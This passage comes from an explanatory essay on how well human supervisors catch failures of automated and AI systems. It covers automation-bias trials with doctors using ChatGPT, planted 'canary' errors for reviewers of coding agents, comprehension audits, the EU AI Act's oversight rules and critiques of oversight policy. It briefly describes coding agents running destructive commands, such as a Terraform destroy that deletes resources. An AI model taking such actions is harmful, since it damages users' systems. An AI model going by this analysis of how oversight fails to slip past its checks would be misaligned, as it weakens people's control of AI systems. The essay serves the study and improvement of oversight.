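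They suggest that training should include failures of every main function, of which the life-support aid has two. A coding agent can fail at writing code, editing files, running commands and summarising its own work. If each function needed an hour of practice, as in the experiment, the training would take four hours, and supervisors would have to repeat some of it whenever a new model made new kinds of error. The training would also leave out any kind of failure that its designers had not thought of.

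Checking more is also not always enough. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found signs of three ways people come to follow wrong advice. Some don't look at the readings that contradict it, some look but decide to trust the aid anyway, and some look without taking in what they see. In the companion experiment, students who followed the wrong diagnosis had usually checked about half the relevant readings, while those who caught it had checked about 89%. But a fifth of those who followed it had looked at every reading they needed.

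Designers could instead make the aid give less advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped pilots when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than they would have with no aid, and the harm was greater with the aid that made recommendations. However, Manzey and colleagues compared three aids that did different amounts of the work and found automation bias with all of them. Giving less advice also leaves people with more of the work they use an aid to avoid.

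### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

A longer course might do more than a warning. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial of doctors in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on how language models work, how to write prompts and how to evaluate a model's answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

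Doctors who saw unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who saw partly erroneous ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The doctors who saw partly erroneous recommendations also chose the right leading diagnosis less often, with an average score of 76.1%, compared with 90.5% for the other group.

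These averages understate the harm of a wrong recommendation because they include three patients whose recommendations were sound. If the errors made no difference for those three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points across all six patients would have been about 23 points for the other three. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the effect on those who read the bad advice was probably larger still.

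Twenty hours of training did not make the doctors immune to the planted errors, but it may still have helped. Every doctor in the trial had taken it, and untrained doctors might have done even worse. According to the AEA RCT Registry's entry for *Trust or Verify?* (2025), doctors earned points for plausible diagnoses, for findings that supported or opposed them, and for sensible next steps, so the score doesn't measure how often they caught the errors. A doctor could lose points without following the planted error, or follow it and still keep many points.

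Half of the recommendations in the altered group were wrong, far more than a doctor would see from a good model. If rare errors are harder to catch, the trial may have made the task too easy. But no real patient was at risk, so the doctors may have been less careful than at work.

### Warnings about particular cases

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, all the doctors were given three recommendations that contained serious errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests on the screen, along with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

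Three AI models produced the ratings. Under the trial plan registered on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, each would rate its confidence in the recommendation, and the average would set the light's colour. The light would be red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three rated their confidence at 100%.

Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, but the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be small. The gain is about half of the loss in the first trial, although the two trials used different models and doctors. The trial also can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure, though only the lights could show doctors which recommendations to question.

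Such lights may work less well on a model's own mistakes. The researchers had inserted the errors, so the three AI models had a good chance of detecting that something was wrong. But models trained on similar material may make the same mistake themselves, and all three could then be confident in it. A green light would give the doctor another reason not to check.

The share of red lights that are false alarms depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose the light turns red for 90% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, nine out of ten red lights are justified. If one in 100 is wrong, only about one in twelve red lights is justified. Doctors would then spend most of their extra effort on sound advice, and they might start to ignore the lights, as people ignore other alarms that are usually false.

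### Accountability, reminders and a second person

People check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) used a flying task like the one in Skitka's earlier experiment and told some students that they would have to justify their performance. Students who were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance made fewer errors of omission and commission. They also verified more of the aid's output, which took more time.

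The result is less clear for professionals. In the study with the false engine fire, Mosier and colleagues also tried to make some of the pilots feel more accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Airline pilots already stand to lose their licences and their lives, so an experimenter can add little to their sense of accountability. A programmer whose employer counts approved changes may have more room to improve, provided the employer stops rewarding speed.

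Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (2001) found that neither on-screen prompts to verify the automation's output nor training about automation bias had a detectable effect on professional crews. In a study of students, similar training reduced commission errors (following wrong advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation failed to flag). This makes sense because receiving advice can remind people to check it, whereas nothing reminds them to check when an alarm fails to sound. A prompt takes only a few seconds, but people soon click through one that appears every time.

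Adding a second person costs much more and may not reduce errors. Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews of students made as many omission and commission errors as people working alone, and errors also persisted in the professional crews. Two people who each caught half of the failures independently would together catch 75%, but people who watch the same display and trust the same aid tend to miss the same things, and each may assume that the other is checking.

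The flight before the Lion Air crash may be an exception, since an off-duty pilot was in the cockpit when the crew worked out what to do. Like the volunteers who caught nearly every engine failure when monitoring was their only task, he had no controls to handle. One flight is weak evidence, but a second reviewer may be more useful if they have no part in the main job and do not see the first reviewer's verdict.

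### Planted threats

Airport screeners look for bombs so rare that most will never see one. Many airports therefore use a system called threat image projection. The software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener decides whether to flag the bag, a message confirms that the threat was a test or reports that the screener missed it. The screener then inspects the bag again without the added picture, in case it also holds a real threat.

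Projecting images of threats into X-rays of bags gives airport screeners the prompt feedback that most supervisors lack, and gives the airport a catch rate for every screener. Schwaninger, Hofer and Wetter (2007) found that screeners caught more of these projected threats after regular computer-based training. This shows that the training carried over to working conditions, but not that the projected images by themselves made anyone better at finding real weapons. That would be very hard to establish, because nobody knows how many real weapons get through.

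Laboratory evidence suggests that planted targets can help. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) interrupted people's search for rare targets with short bursts in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. People then missed fewer of the rare targets, mainly because they had become more willing to report a target, which also produces more false alarms.

Mitchell and colleagues propose something similar for AI agents. They would plant known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output. A reviewer who missed one might then take a break, change tasks or retrain. They have not tested the idea, but there is reason to expect some benefit, because the programmers who saw their results between two rounds of tasks caught more silent defects in the second, and volunteers monitored engine gauges much better when the automation's reliability varied.

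The supervisor described earlier reviews 8,800 outputs a year, of which 1.76 on average are seriously wrong. If the company planted an error in one output in 100, the supervisor would meet 88 planted errors a year and learn each time whether they had caught it. A year of these tests would measure a catch rate of 50% to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to detect whether a new checking habit has raised the rate to 75%, which ten years of real failures might not reveal.

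The formula for the luggage screener gives a rough estimate of how planted errors might affect the number of real failures a supervisor catches. Someone who sees one bad output in 5,000, and sets the cut-off that produces the fewest errors, misses about 91% of the bad outputs. If planted errors raise the frequency to about one in 100, the best cut-off falls and the share missed drops to about 51%. The supervisor would catch 0.7 more real failures a year and raise about 11 false alarms, or roughly 15 for each extra failure caught. This could be worthwhile if a false alarm takes an hour to check and a failure destroys a company's database.

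The calculation assumes that planted errors look exactly like real ones. If they don't, reviewers may learn to spot the planted ones without getting better at catching the rest. Similarly, practice with missed alarms did not help the students catch a wrong diagnosis. A plausible misunderstanding of what the customer wanted is much harder to plant than a wrong sign in a formula, and it may be the more common failure in an AI model's code.

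In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers had got mock weapons and explosives past US airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. Some testers carried the items on their bodies, which a test based on images of bags does not cover.

When a reviewer misses a planted error, someone also has to remove it before it reaches a customer. An airport's software can delete the picture, but faulty code is harder to remove because other people may already have built on it. Mitchell and colleagues add that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to lose its value once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, reviewers whose pay depends on catching planted errors will look for those rather than for errors in general.

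### Practice with surprises

Pilots rehearse emergencies in simulators, but practising emergencies they expect prepares them poorly for unexpected ones. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) tested 18 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator on events such as a stall and an engine failure. The pilots responded promptly and in similar ways when the events came as they did in training. But they had learned the procedures better than they had learned to recognise when to use them, and their responses were slower and more varied when the same events came unexpectedly.

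Landman and colleagues (2018) tested whether less predictable training would help pilots. Ten pilots practised handling faults in a varied order without knowing what was coming, while ten others practised the same faults in a predictable way. In a surprise test afterwards, the first group understood and handled the problem better. That group had taken longer to identify each fault during training, so an instructor who judged the method by how smoothly the sessions went might have dropped it.

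The study was small and tested pilots soon after their training. It also involved faults in the aircraft, not errors by an automated assistant, and its participants knew how to fly. A deeper limit, as Bainbridge pointed out, is that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted operators to learn general strategies instead of set responses. For someone supervising a coding agent, a general strategy might be to find out what a command will affect before judging the reason for it.

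Simulators are expensive, and practice takes people away from their jobs. Software companies could run practice exercises more cheaply by copying a system, breaking the copy and having an agent work on it. Supervisors could also practise stopping the agent, which they cannot do when reviewing finished code.

### Deciding before seeing the answer

Making people commit to their own answer first may keep a system's answer from swaying them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) compared several ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice. In one, people made a decision before they saw the advice, and in others they had to wait for the advice or ask for it. Together, these designs reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation. People tended to like the most effective designs least.

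Having people record their own judgment before they see a system's advice can lead them to reject good advice as well as bad. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI's help. Those who had to record their own findings first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. They seem to have defended the answers they had committed to. With a very accurate system, the extra errors from rejecting good advice could easily outnumber the pieces of bad advice this method helps people reject.

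Deciding first also gives up much of the time that automation saves. A radiologist can read the scan unaided and then look at the software's marks, but a programmer can't write the whole program before looking at the agent's version. It may be enough for supervisors to write down a few expectations first. Grigorev had a rough number in mind when he stopped his agent from creating too many resources, but he had no such expectation about what the destroy command should delete. Listing two or three things it should delete, and one it must not, would have taken him a minute.

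A prediction about a particular action is different from a general rule made in advance, like the rules that did not help people in Yan's experiment.

### Comprehension audits

The newest proposals deal with supervisors who approve work they no longer understand. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI research, in a meeting like a thesis defence. AI companies now have AI write most of their new code, and these audits would require them to show from time to time that some human knows what the code does.

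The auditors would choose an experiment, a component or a change to a system, and study it before telling anyone. The meeting would follow at short notice to prevent cramming, and might last up to 90 minutes. The team would have to explain the design, what the code does, how it can fail and why they made their choices. They could use AI to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. For every important point, at least one team member would have to be able to answer questions. Nobody would have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because the whole field lacks that knowledge.

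A team that failed would have to stop releasing anything that depended on the work until it had fixed the problem. Repeated failures would lead to wider suspensions. Individuals would face no penalty, because fear of punishment would encourage them to hide what they did not know.

Bodkin and colleagues calculate how many audits a company would need. If a share *f* of its projects would fail, the chance that *n* random audits find at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If a quarter of projects would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding one. If one in 20 would fail, it takes 90 audits. The method can therefore detect a widespread loss of understanding with fairly few audits, but it is poor at finding the one project in a hundred that nobody understands. Someone who attended all 17 audit meetings, at 90 minutes each, would spend 25.5 hours in them, and the auditors' preparation would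 probably take far longer.

They also looked for signs that human review is becoming less thorough, using code from 224 organisations with public AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for changes with signs of AI use, and by 54% for the rest. Regular contributors were submitting a median of 183% more code by the end, which could explain most of the decline. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.83 times as much code, the rate would fall by about 65%. Reviewers may have been working just as hard but giving each line about a third of the attention.

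No company has tried comprehension audits, so their rate of false alarms is unknown. A nervous engineer, or one working in a second language, might fail despite understanding the work. Under the proposal, auditors should allow for this, and teams can appeal. It is even less certain how the audits would affect the share of failures that supervisors catch. Understanding probably helps people notice failures, but Grigorev could have passed an audit on Terraform and still missed the swapped state file.

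Bodkin and colleagues expect people to check more if they might be audited, and cite the work of Mosier and colleagues on accountability. This is in some tension with the promise that nobody will suffer for failing, because the students in the accountability experiment had to answer for their own performance, whereas an audited team answers collectively and its members' careers are safe. The threat of a delayed release may be enough to make people check more, but a trial would be needed to find out.

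### Rotating reviewers

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest enforced breaks, sharing long tasks between several people, and moving reviewers between tasks or between work with and without AI. In an old study, Mackworth found that observers could avoid the decline in performance by alternating half-hour watches with half-hour rests. That schedule needs twice as many people, and someone who takes over halfway through an agent's task also has to find out what the agent has done.

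Rest alone seems likely to help reviewers of coding agents only a little. They would still miss about five out of six dangerous commands even if rotation kept them all as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in their sessions.

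## How much protection a human check can be expected to give

Training and planted errors can help supervisors catch more failures, but a company that deploys an automated system still has to estimate how many its supervisors will miss. That estimate may well be too low, because people overestimate how much others learn from failure.

### The belief that failure teaches

After showing that people learn little from wrong guesses, Eskreis-Winkler studied how much people expect others to learn. She, Kaitlin Woolley and colleagues ran 11 experiments for *The exaggerated benefits of failure* (2024), with more than 1,800 participants in all, according to the press release *Success follows failure less often than expected, study finds* (2024). Participants overestimated how often success follows failure. For example, they guessed that 58% of law graduates who had failed the bar exam would pass on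 their second attempt, when the true figure is 35%, as Kellogg Insight's *Why We Shouldn't Romanticize Failure* (2024) reports.

The participants may simply not have known how hard the bar exam is. But in another experiment, everyone read that a trainee teacher had scored 219 out of 300 on a licensing exam, and some also learned that this was a failing score. Only those who knew about the failure were too optimistic about the trainee's next attempt.

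One of the experiments measured learning more directly. Cancer nurses answered a question with two possible answers, and those who got it wrong were told so and later retested. A separate group of nurses predicted that about 86% would get it right the second time, but only about half did, which is what guessing would produce. If nurses who learned nothing guessed, a score of 86% would have meant that 72% had learned from the mistake (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.86).

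Managers share this optimism. The paper's *Online Supplemental Material* describes a survey of 251 managers, 96% of whom thought that people would learn more from a three-question quiz if they got one question wrong than if they got all three right. People with one wrong answer scored 2.40 out of 3 on the test that followed, compared with 2.73 for people with none. The desire to be consistent could explain much of this gap if the test reversed the questions, as the original game did. With the earlier made-up numbers, people who learned equally well from right and wrong answers would score 2.25 after one wrong answer and 2.55 after none. Even so, the managers had expected a difference in the other direction.

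None of these experiments asked about supervisors of automated systems, so we can only infer that the same optimism leads people to overestimate those supervisors. A manager who hears that a supervisor approved a bad output may assume the supervisor will catch the next one, and see no need to pay for practice or feedback. Eskreis-Winkler told Kellogg Insight that people who overestimate others' resilience help them less. In one of her experiments, support for funding addiction programmes rose when participants learned that only 9% of people new to recovery got through the first year without a relapse. Managers might similarly spend more on training if they knew how many failures their supervisors miss.

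People also underestimate how many failures there are. *The Failure Gap* (Eskreis-Winkler, 2026) reports that people think one weapon gets past airport security for every five that actually do. It attributes this to people reporting failures less than successes. Failures in automated systems may go unreported because nobody has noticed them.

### What a catch rate is worth

A simple formula gives the number of failures that get past a supervisor:

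failures that get through = N × p × (1 − d)

Suppose a system makes a million decisions and gets one in 1,000 wrong, which produces 1,000 failures. If the supervisors catch 95% of them, 50 get through. If they catch 33%, as the volunteers with a steady engine monitor did, 670 get through. A company that planned for a 95% catch rate and got 33% would have more than 13 times as many failures to deal with as it expected.

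This is only an illustration, because a catch rate from a laboratory does not carry over to a workplace. The volunteers' monitor failed at least 12 times an hour, and people miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare. The failures also showed clearly on a gauge, whereas some of a real system's failures leave no sign. But a programmer reviewing code has more than a few seconds to notice a problem, can run tests, and may care more about the result than a volunteer does. Nobody can say in general which of these differences matters most. The catch rate depends on the supervisor, the system, the kind of failure and the supervisor's other work.

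The share of failures that supervisors catch, d, also depends on the failure rate, p, so a company can't assume that d will stay the same as the system improves. Suppose the system fails 1,000 times and supervisors catch 95% of the failures, so 50 get through. If the developer halves the failure rate, but the supervisors relax and catch only 82%, 90 get through. If the supervisors had caught only 33% to begin with, halving the failure rate would reduce the number that get through from 670 to at most 500, even if they stopped looking altogether.

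The formula leaves out the harm supervisors do by changing outputs that were right. At a catch rate of 33%, they correct 330 failures, but they also see 999,000 correct outputs. If they wrongly reverse more than about one in 3,000 of those, they add more errors than they remove. A programmer who rejects a good change may waste only an hour, but a judge who wrongly overrides a recommendation to release a defendant puts someone in jail.

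### What a short spell of vigilance adds

If a failure makes supervisors more careful for a while, they should catch more of the failures that come soon afterwards. Suppose that a failure raises the catch rate from d₀ to d₁ for the next k cases. If failures occur independently, the average catch rate is:

d₀ + (d₁ − d₀) × (1 − (1 − p)^k)

The term (1 − p)^k is the chance that k cases in a row contain no failure, so 1 − (1 − p)^k is the chance that a failure comes within k cases of an earlier one, while the supervisor is still alert.

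Suppose each failure raises the catch rate from 33% to 82% for the next 50 cases. The 82% is the rate for volunteers whose engine monitor kept changing. If one case in 1,000 is a failure, only 4.9% of failures come within 50 cases of an earlier one. The average catch rate therefore rises by about 2.4 percentage points, and 646 of every 1,000 failures get through instead of 670.

Vigilance helps much more when failures come in clusters, as they might after a faulty software update. If half of all failures fell within 50 cases of an earlier one, the average catch rate would rise by about 24.5 points, to 57.5%, and 425 failures would get through.

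Both figures are on the high side because they are calculated as if every failure made the supervisor more alert, including those the supervisor misses. If only caught failures have this effect, the gains shrink to roughly 0.8 and 11 points. The jump to 82% is also a guess, and the small experiment with programmers did not settle whether a visible failure makes people more careful at all.

If failures occur independently, vigilance would have to last about 693 cases to cover half of them. That is more than 17 working days for someone who reviews 40 outputs a day, and few people could stay vigilant that long. Planted errors might help more, by renewing the vigilance. If a company planted an error in one output in 100 and told the supervisor about each one afterwards, about 42% of real failures would come within 50 cases after an earlier failure or planted error, and the average catch rate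 would rise by about 21 points.

### Whether people and AI do better together

Experiments can measure whether a person's corrections outweigh the errors they add. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues published a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, which *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, with losses tending to occur on decisions and gains on creating content. The combination usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better than the people, but it beat both when the people were better. The experiments from 2022–23, taken alone, did not show the overall loss.

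More recent experiments with generative AI show a similar pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find the experiments and extract 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35 standard deviations. The earlier review found a gap of 0.23. The agents may have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage by hand.

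A company deciding whether to add a supervisor needs to compare the supervised system with the system alone. If people are better at the task than the AI, a supervised AI could perform worse than people alone but still better than the AI alone. However, companies often automate tasks that a system does better than people, and the 2024 review suggests that adding a person will lower average performance on those tasks.

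However, the supervisor may be there to prevent rare disasters rather than to protect average performance. Many of these experiments had people do a task with the AI's help, and a score averaged over ordinary answers is little evidence of how well people prevent such disasters. A supervisor who slightly lowers a system's average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop it from deleting a database. The results also varied widely between experiments. Combinations of people and AI did better when they divided the work, although other differences between the studies could explain this.

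The people in these experiments also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examines the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on the right answers. Only ten studies included groups that got such feedback. The table shows how humans and AI together compared with the better of the two alone, in standard deviations.

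| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | +0.12 | −0.17 |
| Studies in which the AI explained its answers | +0.30 | −0.31 |

Only the −0.31 is clearly different from zero. It suggests that an explanation can mislead people who never find out whether it was right. With feedback, they can learn which explanations to believe. But no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the studies with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

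The lack of feedback makes these results a poor guide to what people could achieve with good training, but many supervisors work without feedback too. Learning to work well with an AI can also mean learning to defer to it. In the three studies for which Berger and colleagues had trial-by-trial data, people came to agree more with a better-performing AI when they had the information to recognise that it was better. That raises their average score, but it could make a rare failure harder to catch. After an AI model had been right four times, two-thirds of the students using it gave up a correct answer the first time it was wrong.

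### What the EU's AI Act asks of supervisors

The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the provider, usually the developer, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The provider must enable the people overseeing a system to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

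It must also enable them "to remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. This does not require supervisors to resist that tendency or the provider to prevent it, but awareness alone seems to do little, as the pilots' response to the false engine fire suggests.

The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can make exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second person may add little protection, because people who trust the same system tend to miss the same errors.

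The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for those uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The regulation also weakened a duty to train staff. Companies no longer have to ensure that the people who operate their AI systems have a sufficient understanding of AI, but only to help them develop it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

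The requirement about awareness may also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that it binds the provider, whereas over-reliance happens in the organisation that uses the system, partly because of how that organisation arranges people's work. The organisation must assign competent people to oversee the system, but it has no duty to enable their awareness. A regulator would also struggle to prove that a supervisor had been biased, because for many decisions nobody knows what the right answer would have been.

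### When a human check makes things worse

Ben Green of the University of Michigan thinks rules like these can do harm. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) covers 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents he collected from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement. He found that none of those seven defines "meaningful", and that most research suggests people can't do what any of these policies ask of them.

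A check that doesn't work would be merely useless if it had no other effects. Green argues that it also legitimises systems that governments should not be using. Suppose an agency would accept an algorithm that wrongly cut off 50 people's benefits in a million decisions, but not one that did so to 1,000. The algorithm makes 1,000 such errors, and the agency adopts it because it believes that its staff will catch 95% of them. If they catch 33%, then 670 people wrongly lose their benefits, and the agency would have rejected the algorithm if nobody had promised a human check. (The officials who made the decisions before may also have made many mistakes, in which case the algorithm could still be an improvement.)

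Green's evidence includes a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing. The court noted that the score was imperfect and that judges should use their discretion. Studies of judges elsewhere in the United States found that they often override such tools to detain people whom the tools would release, and often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. In London, police officers who reviewed matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they really were.

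This is good evidence that officials cite human discretion to defend flawed tools, and that the discretion can add errors. It is weaker evidence that governments would have rejected the tools without that discretion, since a court might have found another reason to allow the score. People also sometimes override algorithms well. Green cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by an algorithm for screening reports of neglect.

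### What else a human check is for

Besides catching errors, human oversight can promote values such as dignity, legitimacy and accountability, according to *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025). Someone whom an algorithm refuses a loan may want a person to hear their case, even if that person usually agrees with the algorithm. The same paper also says that people trust an AI system more when they know a human is involved. This added trust is an advantage only if the human makes the system more trustworthy. If supervisors catch few errors, the added trust supports Green's argument that they provide a false sense of security.

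Accountability has a similar weakness. A named supervisor gives the public someone to hold responsible, but if only one case in 1,000 is a failure and the supervisor has other duties, even a conscientious supervisor will probably miss many failures. Gaube and colleagues warn against oversight that gives people responsibility for preventing harm without the power to prevent it. Green fears that vendors and agencies will use such supervisors to escape blame. To make accountability useful, an organisation would have to apply it to whoever can change the system or the supervisor's workload.

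Appeals are more promising, since they can correct errors that the first check misses. If the check misses 670 wrong refusals and half are overturned on appeal, 335 remain. Supervisors also learn about some of their misses from appeals, which is feedback they usually lack. But this is selective feedback, because people appeal when the system wrongly refuses them a loan and rarely when it wrongly grants one. Green adds that many of those harmed will not know how to appeal or will be unable to afford it, and that others will win only after the harm is done.

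The best argument for a human check is that nobody can foresee every way a system might fail. Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing AI agents before release can't cover every sequence of actions they might take, so someone has to judge those actions as they happen. An automated check may also miss a kind of failure its designers never thought of, whereas a person might notice that something is wrong without having seen that kind of failure before.

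Catching unforeseen failures could be worth more than catching all the others. Suppose 999 of a system's 1,000 failures cost $100 each and the other, which nobody foresaw, costs $1 million. Catching a third of the ordinary failures saves about $33,000, while a one-in-three chance of stopping the unforeseen one is worth about $333,000. But supervisors' catch rate for unforeseen failures is the hardest to measure, because an experimenter can plant only errors someone has thought of. And supervisors whose attention has drifted may miss strange failures along with ordinary ones.

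People other than supervisors can also catch problems. In the framework of Gaube and colleagues, some people review single outputs, while others look for patterns across many and can have the system retrained. A loan officer may ignore one odd refusal, but an analyst who sees refusals double in one district after an update has good reason to investigate. The analyst can prevent the same failure from happening thousands more times without having to catch individual cases. But the pattern appears only after some people have been harmed, so such monitoring can't replace a check on actions that nobody can undo.

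### Asking for proof

Green would still let governments use algorithms and human oversight, but he would put the burden of proof on whoever relies on the human check. He proposes that an agency first justify in writing why it needs an algorithm and give evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval.

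The AI Act could work in a similar way, depending on how regulators interpret "effectively". The legal analysis *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 14 of the Act with the EU's older data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under the older law, the test is whether a human took part in the decision. Article 14 instead requires that people be able to monitor the system and intervene, so clicking "approve" on everything does not meet it.

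*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways regulators could test human oversight. One is a checklist: an auditor confirms that there is a stop button and that someone has told the supervisors about automation bias. The other is an experiment: supervisors monitor the system for a set period, and the auditor counts how many wrong outputs they catch and correct. Much of the research on training and warnings suggests that a supervisor could satisfy the checklist and still catch few wrong outputs.

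Experiments are expensive, and Langer and colleagues note that they require expertise in fields such as psychology. The results may not transfer from one workplace to another, and may go out of date when the system or the staff change. Experiments that waited for real failures would be even more expensive. To measure a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, an auditor needs about 100 failures. If the system fails once in every 1,000 decisions, that means 100,000 decisions, and someone would have to recheck all of them to find the failures that the supervisors missed. Planting 100 errors would be much cheaper. A fair test would spread them thinly among ordinary work and leave the supervisors with their usual duties.

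Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and running experiments where the result is unclear. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on automation bias, so that companies could learn from experiments others have already run. That would help companies choose a better design, but they still wouldn't know what share of errors their own supervisors catch.

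To decide how much evidence it needs that a human check works, a company can first work out how many failures there would be if the check caught none of them (d = 0). If it could accept all 1,000 failures in a million decisions, the check is extra protection and a rough estimate of its value is enough. If it could accept only 50, it can justify using the system only if the check catches at least 95% of failures, and even the volunteers whose monitor kept changing caught only 82%.
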